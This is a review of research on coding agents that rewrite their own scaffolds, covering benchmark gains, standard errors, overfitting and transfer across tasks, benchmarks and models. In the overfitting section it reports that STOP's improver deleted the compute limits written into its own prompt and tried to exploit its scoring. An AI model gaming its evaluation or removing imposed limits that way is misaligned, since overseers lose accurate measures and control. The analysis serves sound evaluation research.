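# Coding agents that rewrite their own code: benchmark gains and whether they generalise

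## How a coding agent comes to edit its own code

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Given a code repository and a request, such as a bug report, it searches the files, edits them, runs tests and returns a change to the code. The agent is itself a program, so it can be given its own source code as the repository and asked to improve it. Since about 2023, researchers have built systems in which an agent modifies its own code, each new version is scored on a benchmark of programming tasks, and some versions become the starting point for further changes. A well-known example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), raised an agent's score on one such benchmark from 20% to 50%. A higher score on the tasks used to select versions may mean that the agent has become better at programming in general, or only at those tasks.

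### The model and the scaffold

An agent consists of a foundation model, which is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text, and a scaffold, which is the code around the model that turns its output into actions. Many papers call the scaffold the harness. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts, memory, tools and control logic as parts of the scaffold. In a simple coding agent, the scaffold contains a prompt that gives the location of the repository, a function that runs the shell commands the model writes, a function that edits files, and a loop that feeds the results back to the model until the work is finished.

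How many tasks a model solves depends a good deal on its scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of bug-fixing tasks in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a later one. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench, the benchmark family that includes those tasks, compare language models in a separate "Bash Only" ranking. Their main leaderboard compares whole systems.

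In nearly all self-modification experiments, the model's weights stay frozen and only the scaffold changes. One reason is the computation that retraining needs. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that retrain their own model, but leave that to future work for this reason. A scaffold is also easier to change because it is text in a repository, which an agent can edit in minutes and a researcher can restore. Changing only the scaffold limits the gains, since it can make better use of what the model already does but can't teach it anything new.

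*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the program under repair from changes to the agent that repairs it. The two are easy to confuse because both are changes to code. An agent that tries three times to fix a bug has changed only the buggy program. If it adds a retry loop to its own source code, so that it gets three tries at every later task, it has modified itself.

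### One cycle, followed through

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a base agent with two tools, a shell and a file editor. The editor can only display or overwrite a whole file. To correct one line in a thousand-line file, the model has to either find a workaround through the shell or rewrite all thousand lines, which uses extra tokens and risks damaging unrelated code. Over several cycles, the agent replaced this editor with one that makes small, local edits.

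A cycle begins with parent selection, the rule that picks which stored agent to modify. The store is the archive, and at the start it holds only the base agent. Later on, the chance of an agent being the next parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Each agent gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, against roughly 0.05 for a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine children the stronger agent has dropped to about the same weight as the weaker one.

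A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses a task the parent failed. It receives the parent's source code, the log of the failed task, the patch the parent produced, and the benchmark's tests with their results. It is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, and fixes specific to one repository are ruled out. o1 writes its answer as a GitHub issue, the usual format for a bug report or feature request. For the editor, it requests a way to change small sections of a file and leave the rest alone.

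The parent then works on this issue in its own repository, as it would on any other issue. It uses the old editor to write the new one, a whole file at a time. The run produced at least two solutions to much the same request. One child kept the overwrite command and added modes for inserting, deleting or replacing text by line number or by matching a fragment. Another child replaced the command with string replacement. The model supplies the exact old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file.

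Both children went on to the benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues ran in stages because 60 tasks cost about $350. Ten tasks check that a child can still edit code, and 50 more give a rough score. Only a child that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive goes on to a set of 200. The child with the line and fragment modes scored 23.3%, and the one with string replacement scored 40.5%. The editing method may not explain all of this large gap, because the better child came from a parent that could already display a chosen range of lines, and the percentages fit 14 solved tasks out of 60 for the weaker child and 81 out of 200 for the better one.

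Even the direction of such a result would have been hard to predict. On the editing benchmark of Aider (2024), an open-source coding agent, OpenAI's o1-preview model scored 79.7% when it returned whole files and 75.2% when it returned search-and-replace blocks. The blocks save time and tokens, and Aider recommends them for practical use despite the lower score.

The last step is to keep or discard the child, and systems differ in how they decide. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, because a later agent may build on it. A stricter rule is to keep only the best agent so far. The cycle then repeats, and if the child with string replacement becomes a parent, it uses that better tool to write its own successor.

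The argument for testing such systems on programming tasks is that modifying an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also modify itself better. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. However, the agent cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

### From proof to test score

The idea is older than language models. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can prove that switching to the new code now brings higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Its initial software contains a proof searcher and axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own program and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with the required proof, and the machine switches when it finds both.

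The machine must prove that switching to the new code is better than leaving the code as it is, which includes the option of continuing to search and finding something better later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the resources available. However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good.

The new file editor is an improvement of that kind. Proving its value would require axioms that determine how a particular language model will behave when it uses an unfamiliar tool on bug reports that nobody has written yet. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use a benchmark score instead, which explains their system's name. This substitution makes the method workable, but it also creates the problem of generalisation, because a score covers only the tasks in the test, while a proof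 of utility would cover the whole future that the axioms describe.

Two earlier systems had already made this exchange in part. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that takes some other program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code. To score an improver $I$, they averaged the results it achieved over a set $D$ of tasks:

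$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a first attempt at a task, $u$ is the scoring function for that task and $L$ is the language model. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Since the model itself did not change, Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement. They also point out that an improver can do better on the tasks without being better at improving itself.

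The other step was to search over whole agents. Earlier work had mostly varied an agent's prompts. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), argued for searching in code instead, because a general programming language can express any prompt, tool or workflow. In their system, a meta agent writes a task agent (the part that solves tasks) as a Python function, tests it, and stores it with its score in an archive, which it consults before writing the next one. The meta agent itself never improves, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine the task agent and the meta agent are the same program.

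### Where the scores come from

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks drawn from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. A task counts as solved only if the edited code passes two sets of hidden tests: tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and tests that passed both before and after, which check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The score is the share of tasks solved. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it because faulty tests remained and models had seen solutions in training, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified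 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Aider (2024) built Polyglot to be much harder than its previous test. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it contains 225 of the most difficult exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Unit tests check each solution. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails sees the test results and gets a second attempt, and success on either attempt counts. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and showed no test results, so their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

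Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well an agent works at the command line, on tasks such as compiling software, configuring a system or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's 89 hand-written tasks. Each has an instruction, an isolated container, a reference solution, and a test suite that checks whether the agent completed it. The score is again the share of tasks solved.

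### What it would mean for a gain to generalise

Selection tasks are those whose scores decide which agents are kept, while held-out tasks are not used to produce or choose an agent. Researchers can get both by splitting one benchmark. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 tasks for development and 53 for the final test, balanced by difficulty. Solving one more development task raises the development score by almost three percentage points.

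Suppose a run ends with an agent that edits by string replacement and scores well above the base agent on the selection tasks. "The gain generalises" could mean five different things, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

- The gain holds on unseen tasks of the same benchmark. This is the mildest demand, since the new tasks resemble the old ones and may even come from the same software projects.
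- It holds on another coding benchmark. A Polyglot exercise mostly asks for a solution written from scratch in a single file, so an editor that spares long existing files has less to contribute there than on SWE-bench.
- It holds with another foundation model inside the scaffold. Aider's figures for o1-preview are a reason for doubt, since the edit format that saves tokens lowered that model's score.
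- It holds in another domain, such as mathematics or reading comprehension. Where there is no file to edit, a better editor is no use, and any gain has to come from other changes to the scaffold.
- It extends to the ability to improve agents. The test here is whether the new agent produces better children than the base agent would have produced. Without this, each cycle may still add something, but the cycles do not speed each other up.

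Overfitting, by contrast, is a gain on the selection tasks without a matching gain on held-out tasks. Zhou and colleagues warn that when related tasks are used to construct updates, select candidates and report the final result, adaptation to the evaluator can look like general progress. Overfitting can arise in three ways, which require different checks.

One source of the measured gain is luck in selection. Language models sample their output at random, so the same agent solves different tasks on different runs, and on a small test the score also depends on which tasks were chosen. An agent that solves 40% of all tasks will often score six points above or below that on a random 60 of them. A search that tries dozens of agents and reports the best is therefore likely to pick one whose score overstates its ability. Running the chosen agent again, preferably on new tasks, removes this part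 of the gain.

If an agent has been tuned to particular tasks, it really has changed, so repeated runs on the same tasks will confirm the gain. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first 60 selection tasks on SWE-bench come from two of the 12 projects, Django and Sphinx, and the model that proposes improvements sees the hidden tests of a failed task. The scaffold could easily become tuned to those two projects. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of memorised test cases, which is evidence against the crudest form of tuning but hardly against subtler ones. Testing the agent on held-out tasks from other projects would reveal such tuning.

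The remaining route is gaming the metric, where the agent raises its score by satisfying the scoring procedure without doing the work. Zelikman and colleagues encountered this while building STOP. They first put the limits on computation in the improver's own prompt, which it could edit, and later versions of the improver deleted the limits and tried to exploit the scoring. Held-out tasks help little against this, because a trick that exploits the scoring procedure on one set of tasks will usually work on the next.

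## Benchmark gains in self-modification runs

In spring 2025, two groups published the first large gains from coding agents that edit their own repositories. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024. In both cases, the initial agent solved a fifth or less of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the best agent solved about half. The 2026 runs start with much stronger agents, and some cost a small fraction of what the earlier runs did.

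### The 2025 runs

SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (April 2025), starts from a fairly elaborate program. The base agent can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and pass parts of a job to sub-agents, which are further model calls with their own prompts. Another model call checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can cancel work that has got stuck. Like the base agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), SICA's base agent cannot edit just part of a file.

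Each iteration has two steps. The newest agent works through a set of benchmarks, and the program stores the results. Then the best agent so far reads the stored results, picks an improvement and writes the next agent. "Best" means highest utility:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

$p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars, and $t$ is the time in seconds. The program stops the agent at 300 seconds and halves the utility. Ten percentage points of score are worth as much as saving $2 or 60 seconds per problem, so an agent gains little by solving a few more tasks if doing so greatly raises the cost.

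Robeyns and colleagues tested the agent on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks they made. In one, the agent must reproduce an edit from a real project's history. In the other, it must find where a project defines a given symbol. The run took 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. The SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 53%, but it reached 38% at iteration 4, fell to 27% by iteration 8, jumped to 47%, fell to 27% again at iteration 13 and peaked at iteration 14. Neither 17% nor 53% is a whole number of tasks out of 50, so the scores can't come from a single complete pass over the set. The LiveCodeBench score rose much less, from 65% to 71%, with a low of 54% in between.

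DGM followed in May 2025, with a revised version in 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote all the modifications and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, worked on the Polyglot tasks. On SWE-bench, agents faced the same stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks as the new file editor. On Polyglot, an agent that solved more than 40% of the first ten tasks went on to a set of 50. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, so many did not reach the later stages.

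The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the base agent. On a subset of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on all 225 Polyglot tasks, where the base agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The base agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks do not seem to be easier in general. The best agent scored about seven points lower on the full set, as would be expected if it had been selected partly because it got lucky on the 50 tasks.

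The most often quoted gain, on SWE-bench, comes from a single run that took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Polyglot, which is far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks with o3-mini. Three runs there gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50-task set.

The run's final score of 50% roughly matched that of an agent people had already designed around the same Claude model. That open-source agent, OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The run started far below this level because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept their base agent minimal, so that improvements would be easy to see. Catching up with known scaffold designs is a real achievement for an automatic process, but it is little evidence about whether the process can go beyond them.

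### Runs from 2026

DGM bases each modification on a single failed task. This is weak evidence, because the failure may come from a flaw in the scaffold or from a bad guess that the model would not repeat. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps this kind of edit, which it calls clonal mutation, and adds two others based on comparing logs already in the archive.

In a reaction-norm mutation, an agent receives its own logs from two tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a weakness or contrast across both. (In biology, a reaction norm describes how one genotype turns out in different environments.) In a cross-lineage hybridization, the logs come from two agents on different branches that tried the same task. If only one of them solved it, the other has to work out what the successful agent did differently and build that habit into its own code,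 without copying source code. In one case, an agent solved a JavaScript exercise because it had learned to treat test files as an exact specification of names, expected values and error messages. An agent on another branch that had failed the exercise used that log to modify itself, and its child solved the exercise too. The program picks at random among the kinds of edit possible at the time, with weights of 45% for each new kind and 10% for the old one.

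Liu and colleagues give a simple argument for comparing failures. Suppose that a scaffold has $L$ features, that each task needs $k$ of them to work, and that one defective feature caused a failure. A single failed task leaves $k$ suspects. If the same defect caused a second failure, the culprit must lie among the features both tasks need, and the expected number of those is

$$1+\frac{(k-1)^2}{L-1}$$

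With the simulation's values of $L=100$ and $k=5$, the list of suspected causes shrinks from five to about 1.2. The weak point is the assumption that two failures share a cause. The agent has to guess whether they do, and a wrong guess could lead it to fix a weakness that does not exist. In the simulation, MGM loses its advantage when comparing failures does not improve the diagnosis.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, and were limited to 24 self-modifications and 200 evaluations. An evaluation is one agent attempting one task, so the whole search made only as many attempts as DGM used to evaluate one promising agent. The score on the Polyglot subset rose from 50.8% to 93.2% in 40 hours on eight GPUs. The final agent then solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full set, or 93.3%. Liu and colleagues' headline of 50.8% to 93.3% compares a starting score on the subset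 with a final score on the full set, but this hardly matters because the final agent scored almost the same on both. The subset nominally has 60 tasks, but the percentages match 30 and 55 solved out of 59, possibly because the task list that Zhang and colleagues published contains one Python exercise twice.

MGM went from solving 41 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks (68.3%) to solving 47 (78.3%). A passage in the appendix gives 61.7% for what looks like the same final result, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs.

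Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT, September 2026), reused DGM's base agent and o3-mini and tried to make the search faster. Running the benchmark takes most of the time, so they use a language model to compare each new agent's code with that of up to ten of the strongest stored agents. The search can then build on a promising agent before its benchmark results arrive. A 30-step run took under five hours, cost about $150 and raised the score on the full Polyglot set from 14.2% to 35.1%. Three repeats ended between 32.0% and 35.6%, and all four results beat DGM's 30.7%. However, the models that wrote and judged the modifications, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, are newer than anything DGM used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method.

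*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most recent run, ELITE, in which no benchmark results influence how the agent is modified. A model reads the agent's source code, proposes several improvements and implements each one in a separate copy of the same parent. It then inspects the resulting programs and writes a single child that combines the changes that work together. Automatic checks confirm that the child runs and has the required interfaces.

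On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench with longer tasks, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same set-up, DGM reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a variant that judges an agent by its descendants, reached 88.3%. These differences amount to one or two tasks. Because ELITE never chose an agent for its score, lucky selection and overfitting to the selection tasks can't explain its 25-point gain. The result also suggests that, in this set-up, the benchmark added little to what a capable model could work out by reading the code. However, performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the check for working programs. This is consistent with the DGM results, in which almost half of the new agents could no longer edit code.

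### How precise these scores are

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If an agent solves a share $p$ of all tasks of some kind, and the test contains $n$ of them drawn at random, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50% score is about 6.5 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so it runs from 37% to 63% on 60 tasks and from 43% to 57% on 200. DGM's final score is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the human-designed agent's 51.0%.

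A gain is the difference between two such scores, and its standard error combines both:

$$SE_{\text{gain}}=\sqrt{SE_{\text{before}}^2+SE_{\text{after}}^2}$$

The table applies this to the main results.

| Run | Date | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | April 2025 | 50, SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% | 36 | 8.8 |
| DGM | May 2025 | up to 200, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
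| DGM | May 2025 | 50, Polyglot | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| DGM | May 2025 | 225, Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| MGM | August 2026 | 59, Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 42.4 | 7.3 |
| MGM | August 2026 | 60, SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| SIFT | September 2026 | 225, Polyglot | 14.2% | 35.1% | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| ELITE | November 2026 | 60, SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | 25.6 | 7.8 |

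The range for DGM allows for the base agent's score coming from either 60 or 200 tasks, since the base agent scored 20% and a child agent with that score would not have been tested on all 200.

All but one of the gains are more than two and a half standard errors from zero, so chance in the draw of tasks is a poor explanation for them. The exception is MGM's ten-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the base agent solved 41 tasks and the evolved agent solved 47. The standard error formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty here, because both agents attempted the same 60 tasks. How much it does so depends on which tasks each agent solved, and the totals don't show this. If the evolved agent gained six tasks and lost none, a result this lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it gained ten and lost four, the figure is about 18%.

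Changes between single steps of a run are much harder to interpret than the overall rise. When two agents each score around 50% on 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about nine points. SICA's fall from 44% to 27% at iteration 13 is a little under two standard errors, so it could reflect a harmful edit or chance. Chance can also make a good agent miss DGM's threshold of 40% on 60 tasks. An agent that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run has about a one in four chance of missing it. The problem is worst when an agent has attempted only a few tasks. In MGM's Polyglot run, two agents had perfect records, from 4 and 15 attempts, but Liu and colleagues sensibly chose one that had solved 91% of 35 tasks.

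The formula assumes a random draw of tasks, but DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, with 153 from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. As an estimate for software repositories in general, 50% is therefore much less certain than the standard error of 3.5 points suggests. The formula also ignores the effect of picking the best agent after seeing the scores. The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is only about one standard error of the 50-task score, so it would prove little on its own. But Fu and colleagues saw almost the same drop in a run with the model Qwen3-30B, where the best score on 50 tasks was 38% and the final score on all 225 was 31.1%. The close agreement of DGM's three Polyglot runs is not evidence against this effect, because they used the same 50 tasks and each contributed its highest score.

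### What the agents changed

Zhang and colleagues published the code changes that led to their best SWE-bench agent. There are six.

1. A check rejects a patch that is empty or changes only test files, and the agent tries again, up to three times in all.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor replaces a passage of text and leaves the rest of the file alone.
4. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages, keeps the last two and carries on.
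5. The agent produces up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose among them.
6. Each new attempt sees the earlier patches with their test results, and the judge steps in only if several candidates tie for the best test score.

The viewer, the editor and the summaries are ordinary software engineering. They let the model do the same work with less text or continue where it would otherwise have crashed, and they would help with almost any repository. The check for empty patches is similar, although it uses an extra attempt when it finds one.

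The last two changes are a form of test-time scaling. As written, the loop makes three attempts at every task that yields valid patches, even if the first passes all the tests it can run. The memory of earlier attempts would have no use without the extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues confirm that their better agents generally cost more to run than the base agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

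The order of the changes gives a rough idea of how much each group contributed. The agent with the string-replacement editor, which scored 40.5%, appears to be the one in this line of descent. If so, about two-thirds of the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% came before the agent began making three attempts at every task. The remaining 9.5 points came with the summaries, the extra attempts and the memory of earlier attempts. Properly separating the effect of better engineering from that of more computation would require giving the base agent three attempts and a judge as well.

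SICA provides better evidence that a large gain need not be expensive, because its utility function penalises cost and time. Its agents wrote editing tools that work with line ranges and differences between file versions. In iteration 9, they added a tool that finds a symbol's definition by parsing the code, and the SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47%. Over the whole run, the average cost per problem across all four benchmarks fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds, while the SWE-bench score rose to 51%. The agent that scored 53% was somewhat more expensive than the base agent, at $2.20 per problem, but still faster. Robeyns and colleagues note that the symbol finder may have benefited from the benchmarks being mostly in Python, so even a useful tool can help more on the benchmarks than in programming in general.

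MGM's Polyglot agent reached 93% through three modifications. The first is an instruction to read the existing code and tests before writing anything. The second requires the model to list the exact class names, method signatures and error messages that the tests expect, and to check its solution against the list. The third runs the task's tests after the model writes its solution and feeds the output back to it, for up to five rounds of repair. Reading the specification first is sound practice in any language. The repair rounds use more computation and also change what the score measures. Liu and colleagues write that agents had no access to private tests during evolution, but they do not make clear how the tests the agent runs relate to the tests that decide its score. If the two overlap, 93% is the success rate of an agent that can check its answers before submitting them. DGM's runs and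 the public leaderboard both restrict access to test results more tightly, so comparisons of MGM with either are doubtful, including Liu and colleagues' claim that their small model surpasses GPT-5.

MGM's changes on SWE-bench Verified show that one edit can combine general and specific improvements. The evolved agent traces a failing test to the code that probably caused the failure, revises its patch if tests still fail, and removes parts of the patch that have little to do with the problem or with the files it has read. Any programmer could use that routine, but the tool the agent wrote for tracing concentrates on docstrings and "autodoc" failures. Autodoc is a component of Sphinx, the source of 25 of the 60 selection tasks. Liu and colleagues regard the underlying skill as general, and they may be right, but the tool itself looks fitted to the projects on which the agent was tested.

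### Where the agents started

The gains of 2025 started from scores that are now very low. In May 2025, DGM's base agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks. In August 2026, before any self-modification, MGM's base agent solved 68.3% of 60 tasks that DGM had also used, which is 48 points above DGM's starting score and 18 above its final one. According to a note in its code, MGM's base agent was adapted from DGM's, so most of the difference probably comes from the model, including whatever it had seen of the benchmark in training. On Polyglot, the starting scores were 14.0% in 2025 and 50.8% in 2026. A year of progress in language models thus raised the score more than two weeks of self-modification did, even though MGM used a small open model well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

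Gains should shrink as the base agent improves, because a stronger agent has fewer obvious flaws to repair. Repairs such as the new editor produced a large part of DGM's 30-point gain. MGM's uncertain ten-point gain on SWE-bench Verified fits this expectation. ELITE's result is evidence against a general rule, since its agent began at 60.0% on a harder benchmark in November 2026 and still gained 25 points.

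## Transfer to unseen tasks, other coding benchmarks and other models

Most of the gains reported so far were measured on the same tasks used to choose which agents to keep. Several groups have run their finished agents on tasks not used in the search, on other coding benchmarks, or with a different model in the scaffold. The share of the gain that carries over ranges from nearly all to almost none.

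### Unseen tasks from the same benchmark

DGM's best Polyglot agent fell from 38.0% on its 50 selection tasks to 30.7% on the full set of 225. The full set includes those 50 tasks, so the drop understates the selection effect, but subtraction gives the score on the other tasks. The agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks and 69 of the 225, which leaves

$$\frac{69-19}{225-50}=\frac{50}{175}\approx 28.6\%$$

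The base agent solved 7 of the 50 selection tasks and 32 of all 225 tasks, so it solved 25 of the other 175 (14.3%). The gain is 24.0 percentage points on the selection tasks and 14.3 points on the other 175, which is about 60% as large.

The gain on the 175 tasks has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so there is little doubt that the agent improved. The figure of 60% is much less certain, because the two gains differ by 9.7 points, with a standard error of about 9.4. The subtraction also assumes that the agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks in both evaluations. If it was lucky the first time and solved only 16 in the full run, it scored 30.3% on the other 175.

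The 175 tasks are also not entirely new. Nine of them are among the ten that DGM used as a first filter. The tenth, a Python exercise, is among the 50. Others are probably similar to selection tasks, since Exercism offers many exercises in several languages. One exercise, "wordy", appears among the 50 in Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, used the same tasks to test DGM-Hyperagents, which extends DGM by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that produces modifications. They report medians over five runs, so the table's last column is only approximate for their system.

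| Agent | 50 selection tasks | All 225 tasks | Other 175 tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, base | 14.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DGM, best | 38.0% | 30.7% | 28.6% |
| DGM-Hyperagents, initial | 14.0% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| DGM-Hyperagents, best | 34.0% | 26.7% | 24.6% |

The best agents of both systems score 7.3 points lower on the full set than on the subset. In DGM-Hyperagents, the initial agent drops too, although nobody selected it for its score. If the subset is easier for this kind of agent, nearly nine-tenths of the gain carries over to the other tasks (17.7 points out of 20.0). If the initial agent was lucky on the subset, the true gain there was more than 20 points and a smaller share carries over. The gain on the full set is fairly stable across runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.1% to 28.0% for the final score.

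MGM's Polyglot agent scored no lower on unseen tasks than on the tasks used to select it. It solved 55 of the 59 distinct selection tasks (93%) and 210 of all 225, so it solved 155 of the 166 unseen tasks (also 93%). Its success rate ranges from 90% in Rust to 97% in Python, so the result doesn't depend on one language. But Liu and colleagues do not report the base agent's score on the full set, so we don't know how much of the gain carries over to unseen tasks. And if the agent could run the tests that decide its score, it had the same advantage on the unseen tasks.

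There is no similar estimate for DGM's headline result on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues scored their best agent only on the 200 tasks used in the search, not on the other 300. Some later work does hold out tasks from that benchmark. *Evo²* (2026), which describes a system that changes model weights as well as the scaffold, reports that its best agent solved 48.3% of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 41.0% for an agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM).

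### From one benchmark to another

Zhang and colleagues also ran each of their two best agents on the benchmark that the other had been evolved on. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the base agent scored 14.2%. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the base agent scored 20.0%. One way to compare these results is to ask how much of the gain from direct evolution each visiting agent recovers:

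$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{visiting agent}-\text{base agent}}{\text{directly evolved agent}-\text{base agent}}$$

On Polyglot this is 14.7 points out of 16.5, or 89%. On SWE-bench it is 4.5 points out of 30.0, or 15%.

The first result is strong evidence of transfer, because a gain of 14.7 points on 225 tasks is nearly four standard errors from zero. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did about as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored 28.6% on the 175 tasks not used to select it. So 80 rounds of selection on Polyglot gave no visible advantage on new Polyglot tasks over 80 rounds on SWE-bench.

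The evidence for transfer in the other direction, from Polyglot to SWE-bench, is weak. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 49 of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 40 for a base agent with a 20% success rate. This 4.5-point gain has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. Sampling error does not explain the asymmetry between the two directions, though. The agent evolved on the other benchmark trails the one evolved directly by 1.8 points on Polyglot and by 25.5 points on SWE-bench, and each difference has a standard error of four to five points.

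The experiment can't show whether real repositories teach an agent more than short exercises do, because the two runs used different models to attempt the tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on SWE-bench and o3-mini on Polyglot. The base scores indicate that each agent also had to switch models when it was tested on the other benchmark. The base agent's 14.2% on Polyglot is its score with o3-mini (it scores 32.0% with Claude), and its 20.0% on SWE-bench is its score with Claude (it scores 23.0% with o3-mini).

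With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent scores 33.3% on Polyglot itself, only 1.3 points more than the base agent. Most of its advantage therefore disappeared when the model changed, even though the benchmark stayed the same. Separating the effect of changing the model from that of changing the benchmark would require running the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the cross-benchmark results as "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting", because each agent improved on a benchmark it had never used. The SWE-bench agent's results support this claim, and its success on Polyglot is more impressive because the model changed too. The Polyglot agent's results hardly support it. The gains also may not all reflect skill, because the SWE-bench agent makes extra attempts, which can raise the score on almost any benchmark without improving any single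 attempt. These extra attempts may account for much of the gain on Polyglot, where a precise editor is less useful.

### Other programming languages and harder repositories

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM only on the Python tasks in Polyglot and then tested the best agent on the other languages. It did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all the languages and somewhat worse on the rest, but it still clearly outperformed the base agent and Aider on the languages it had not evolved on. This is a mild test because many exercises recur across languages, but it shows that most of the improvement was not specific to Python.

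*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes running the same evolution procedure separately for eight programming languages and three models, on tasks from real repositories. Most combinations produced an agent that beat both its starting scaffold and a hand-designed one on held-out tasks, but two groups of combinations showed no gain. The evolved scaffolds had much the same general working method in every language, and this common part could be moved between languages or merged into one universal scaffold. The parts specific to each language's build tools and conventions had almost nothing in common and had to be evolved again for each language. This is consistent with the small loss that DGM's Python agent had in other languages.

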